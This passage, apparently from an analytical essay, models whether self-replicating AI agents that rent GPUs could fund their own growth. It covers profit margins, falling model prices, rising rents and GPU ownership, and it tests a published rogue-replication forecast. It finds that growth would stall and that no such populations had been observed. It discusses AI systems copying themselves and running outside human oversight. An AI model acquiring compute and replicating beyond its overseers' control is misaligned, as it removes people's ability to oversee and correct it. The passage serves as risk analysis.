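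A market ten times as large would delay all this by only about 22 days. A thinner starting margin would matter more. Agents that started with a margin of 49 cents an hour, enough to double every month, would stop at 0.18 M if e were 1 and at 0.39 M if e were 2.

The value of e for agents' work is unknown and probably varies a lot between kinds of work. A company needs only one set of annual accounts, however cheap accounting becomes, but it might commission far more software if software cost less. If e were 0.5, the population would stop growing at 0.35 M.

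The model also holds rivals' supply fixed. Some rivals might leave the market as prices fell, which would make room for more copies. But anyone who saw agents earning back their capital in nine days could rent GPUs and do the same, and the limit applies to everyone's combined supply. A competitor with lower costs could push the price below $3.43 per paid hour, the lowest price the agents can accept at 80% utilisation.

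The agents could move into another market when the first one filled up, but they would start there without a reputation or clients. Growth would then depend on how quickly they found new kinds of work.

### Better models lower the price too

Even a lone agent's pay could fall, because its customers can buy better and cheaper models every few months. A customer who can get the same result from a cheap model has little reason to pay an agent much more.

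In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) estimated the price of reaching a given score on tests of science, mathematics and programming. They multiplied archived token prices from April 2024 to November 2025 by the number of tokens each model used. Among models that offered the best value when they came out, the price of a given score fell five- to tenfold a year. Counting tokens accounts for the tendency of newer models to write much more before answering, which price per token alone would miss.

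If the price of an agent's work fell fivefold a year and the rent stayed at $2.74, average revenue would drop from $5.00 to $2.74 in about four and a half months. Because the margin would shrink throughout that time, the population would double only about nine times, from one copy to about 680. At a constant margin, it would double 21 times, to about two million.

Gundlach and colleagues found that prices fell 31-fold a year for the most demanding range of scores on the science test and 1.7-fold for the easiest. At the faster rate, the margin would disappear in two months. An agent that sells work only the newest models can do might therefore have high margins but little time to reinvest its profits.

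#### More output from the same GPU

Better models also let a GPU do more work. If the price of a task halves but an agent completes twice as many tasks an hour, its revenue doesn't change. An agent that rents an H100 can switch to each new open-weight model, so it should get some of this benefit.

Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the efficiency with which models use computing power improves roughly threefold a year. To separate this from other causes of falling prices, they looked only at open-weight models, which should carry little extra profit because anyone can sell them, and then removed the effect of cheaper hardware. The rest of the fall in prices came from better chips and stronger competition, neither of which helps an agent with an H100 do more work.

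The table assumes that this improvement triples the agent's output per GPU-hour each year and that it can sell all the extra work.

| Annual fall in price per task | Output per GPU-hour | Time until the margin disappears | Doublings by then | Copies from one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold | Constant | 3.1 months | 6.6 | 96 |
| Fivefold | Constant | 4.5 months | 9.4 | 680 |
| Tenfold | Triples each year | 6.0 months | 12.6 | 6,200 |
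| Fivefold | Triples each year | 14 months | 30 | More than the world's GPUs |

In the last row, the main limit would be a shortage of customers or GPUs rather than falling prices. The result is very sensitive to the efficiency estimate. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), which also relies on Gundlach's work, puts efficiency growth at 3.22-fold a year, with a 90% interval from 1.54 to 6.75. With a fivefold fall in prices, the margin would disappear after six months at the low end of that interval, while revenue per GPU-hour would rise at the high end.

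Some of the improvement comes from models that need fewer tokens. According to Epoch AI, in April 2025 OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test. Eight months later, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. The cost fell only about threefold, because GPT-5.2 cost more per token.

An agent that has to use the best model available to keep its customers would benefit less. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the newest leading models rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because the models were larger and reasoned for longer. Such an agent might complete fewer tasks per GPU-hour with each new model, and would need to charge more for each task.

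#### Evidence that prices are falling more slowly

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) found a much slower decline. It combined about 21,000 list prices with test scores to estimate how the price per token changed for models of equal ability. That price fell by about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. It didn't fall from January to July 2026.

Zhu also tried to measure the price per completed task, which is closer to what an agent sells, but could not tell whether it had risen or fallen. This is weak evidence that task prices are stable, because his token counts came from a single measurement in mid-2026, which he had to apply to all the earlier months. His data also covered only 14 of the 87 models behind Emberson and Roodman's estimate that the cost of reaching a given level of performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023.

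The two studies disagree mostly because they measure different things. Gundlach and colleagues followed the best-value models, while Zhu's main index averages over everything on sale. An agent has to compete with the cheapest model that can do the job, so Gundlach's rate is probably the better guide for 2024 and 2025. But Zhu's data extend eight months further, and they show even the cheapest fairly capable models becoming only about 37% cheaper per token each year. A pause in the price decline in 2026 would also make sense, since GPU rents were rising and every token needs GPU time. A fivefold annual fall in prices is therefore a reasonable warning for a population of agents, but it may be too pessimistic as a forecast for 2027.

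The price of a given level of ability also falls in steps. Zhu found that half the total decline happened in two months, February and September 2025, when more capable models came out at about the same price per token as existing ones. His index fell by about 21% in September. If an agent's revenue fell by as much in one month, its doubling time would increase from 6.5 days to 12. A second such drop would increase it to 35 days, and after a third the agent would be losing money.

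### Rising rents

If better models let each GPU do more paid work, companies will pay more to rent one, so the higher output might benefit GPU owners more than the agents that rent from them.

The agents' own demand would also push up rents, as Epoch AI thinks OpenAI's and Anthropic's probably did in 2026. OpenAI's computing power had been growing about fourfold a year. In the reference case, the agents would take about four and a half months to reach the number of GPUs OpenAI had at the end of 2025, and they would need as many again within the next week. Rents would be unlikely to stay at $2.74 with demand growing that fast.

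If rents rose at their 2026 pace of 35% a year and revenue stayed at $5.00, the margin would last two years. If pay also fell fivefold each year, the profitable period would be 3.8 months, compared with 4.5 months if rents stayed constant.

An agent that owns its GPU would fare better if rents rose. At $6 an hour, a renter with $5.00 of hourly revenue would lose $1 an hour. The owner would still make $4.50 after power and hosting, or could stop working and rent out the GPU at 90% occupancy for a profit of $4.90. Another GPU would probably cost more by then, so the owner's wealth would increase more than its growth rate.

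Owning its GPUs doesn't protect an agent from falling pay. If pay fell fivefold each year, an owned H100 would cover its power and hosting for about 17 months, but would earn only about $18,200 above those costs in that time. That is less than half of its $40,000 purchase price, so a population of owners couldn't replace its GPUs with its earnings from work. If rents held up, owners would soon make more by renting their GPUs out than by working.

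### Testing a published forecast

*AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline* (Ånestrand, May 2025), a variation on the AI 2027 scenario, gives dates and numbers that we can compare with these calculations. In it, a developer releases a sufficiently capable open-weight model in mid-2026, and people use it to launch AI systems that copy themselves and run without human oversight. There are about 100,000 of these systems by November 2026, a million in early 2027 and 1.7 million by mid-2027.

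The scenario gives only approximate dates, so the implied doubling times below are based on growth starting on 1 July 2026 and the later counts applying to mid-November, 1 March and 1 July.

| Period | Number of agents | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| July to mid-November 2026, starting from one agent | 1 to 100,000 | 8 days |
| July to mid-November 2026, starting from a thousand | 1,000 to 100,000 | 21 days |
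| Mid-November 2026 to March 2027 | 100,000 to 1 million | 32 days |
| March to July 2027 | 1 million to 1.7 million | 5 months |

The larger starting number is more realistic, because in the scenario many people launch agents at once. A doubling time of about three weeks is slower than the reference case but still requires agents that clearly cover their costs, unless someone else pays. Ånestrand includes outside money. About 70% of the agents concentrate on earning income, often with starting funds from the people who launched them, and another 20% work on cyberwarfare and begin with government resources. Some of the income also goes to the agents' owners instead of new copies. We therefore can't infer the payback period of a self-funding copy from the implied doubling times.

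Growth slows sharply even in this alarming scenario. Ånestrand writes that in November 2026 the population has not yet reached "saturation", the point where bottlenecks make further growth difficult. In the first half of 2027 its doubling time rises from weeks to months, although a stronger model leaks and replaces most of the earlier agents. A reply, apparently by Ånestrand, in the comments on the LessWrong copy of *AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline* says the stronger model needs so much computing power that the population could never exceed a few million.

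That limit is plausible. If each agent needed its own eight-GPU server, three million agents would use 24 million GPUs, about half of the 48 million H100-equivalents that might exist at the end of 2026. The agents would probably run out of money before they ran out of GPUs. At $2.74 per GPU-hour, one million such agents would owe $192 billion a year in rent, more than four times the annualised revenue of nearly $45 billion that Epoch AI reported for Anthropic in May. Batching would reduce the rent by letting many agents share a server, but they would still have to find customers.

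By December 2026 there was no public evidence of 100,000 self-replicating agents, or of any large population that paid for its own computing. The most direct statement comes from the anonymous website Rogue AI Agent Tracker, which in June reported no observed cases of agents lasting in the wild or obtaining new infrastructure independently. The source is weak, and a June report is too early to test a forecast for November. At most, it shows that the growth hadn't begun earlier than forecast.

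The 100,000 agents could stay hidden in market totals, since if each used one GPU, they would occupy only about 0.2% of the world's stock. But they would be paying cloud companies $6.6 million a day, which they would need to earn from customers. Agents with published accounts, such as Sami and Mona, hadn't covered the costs of a single copy.
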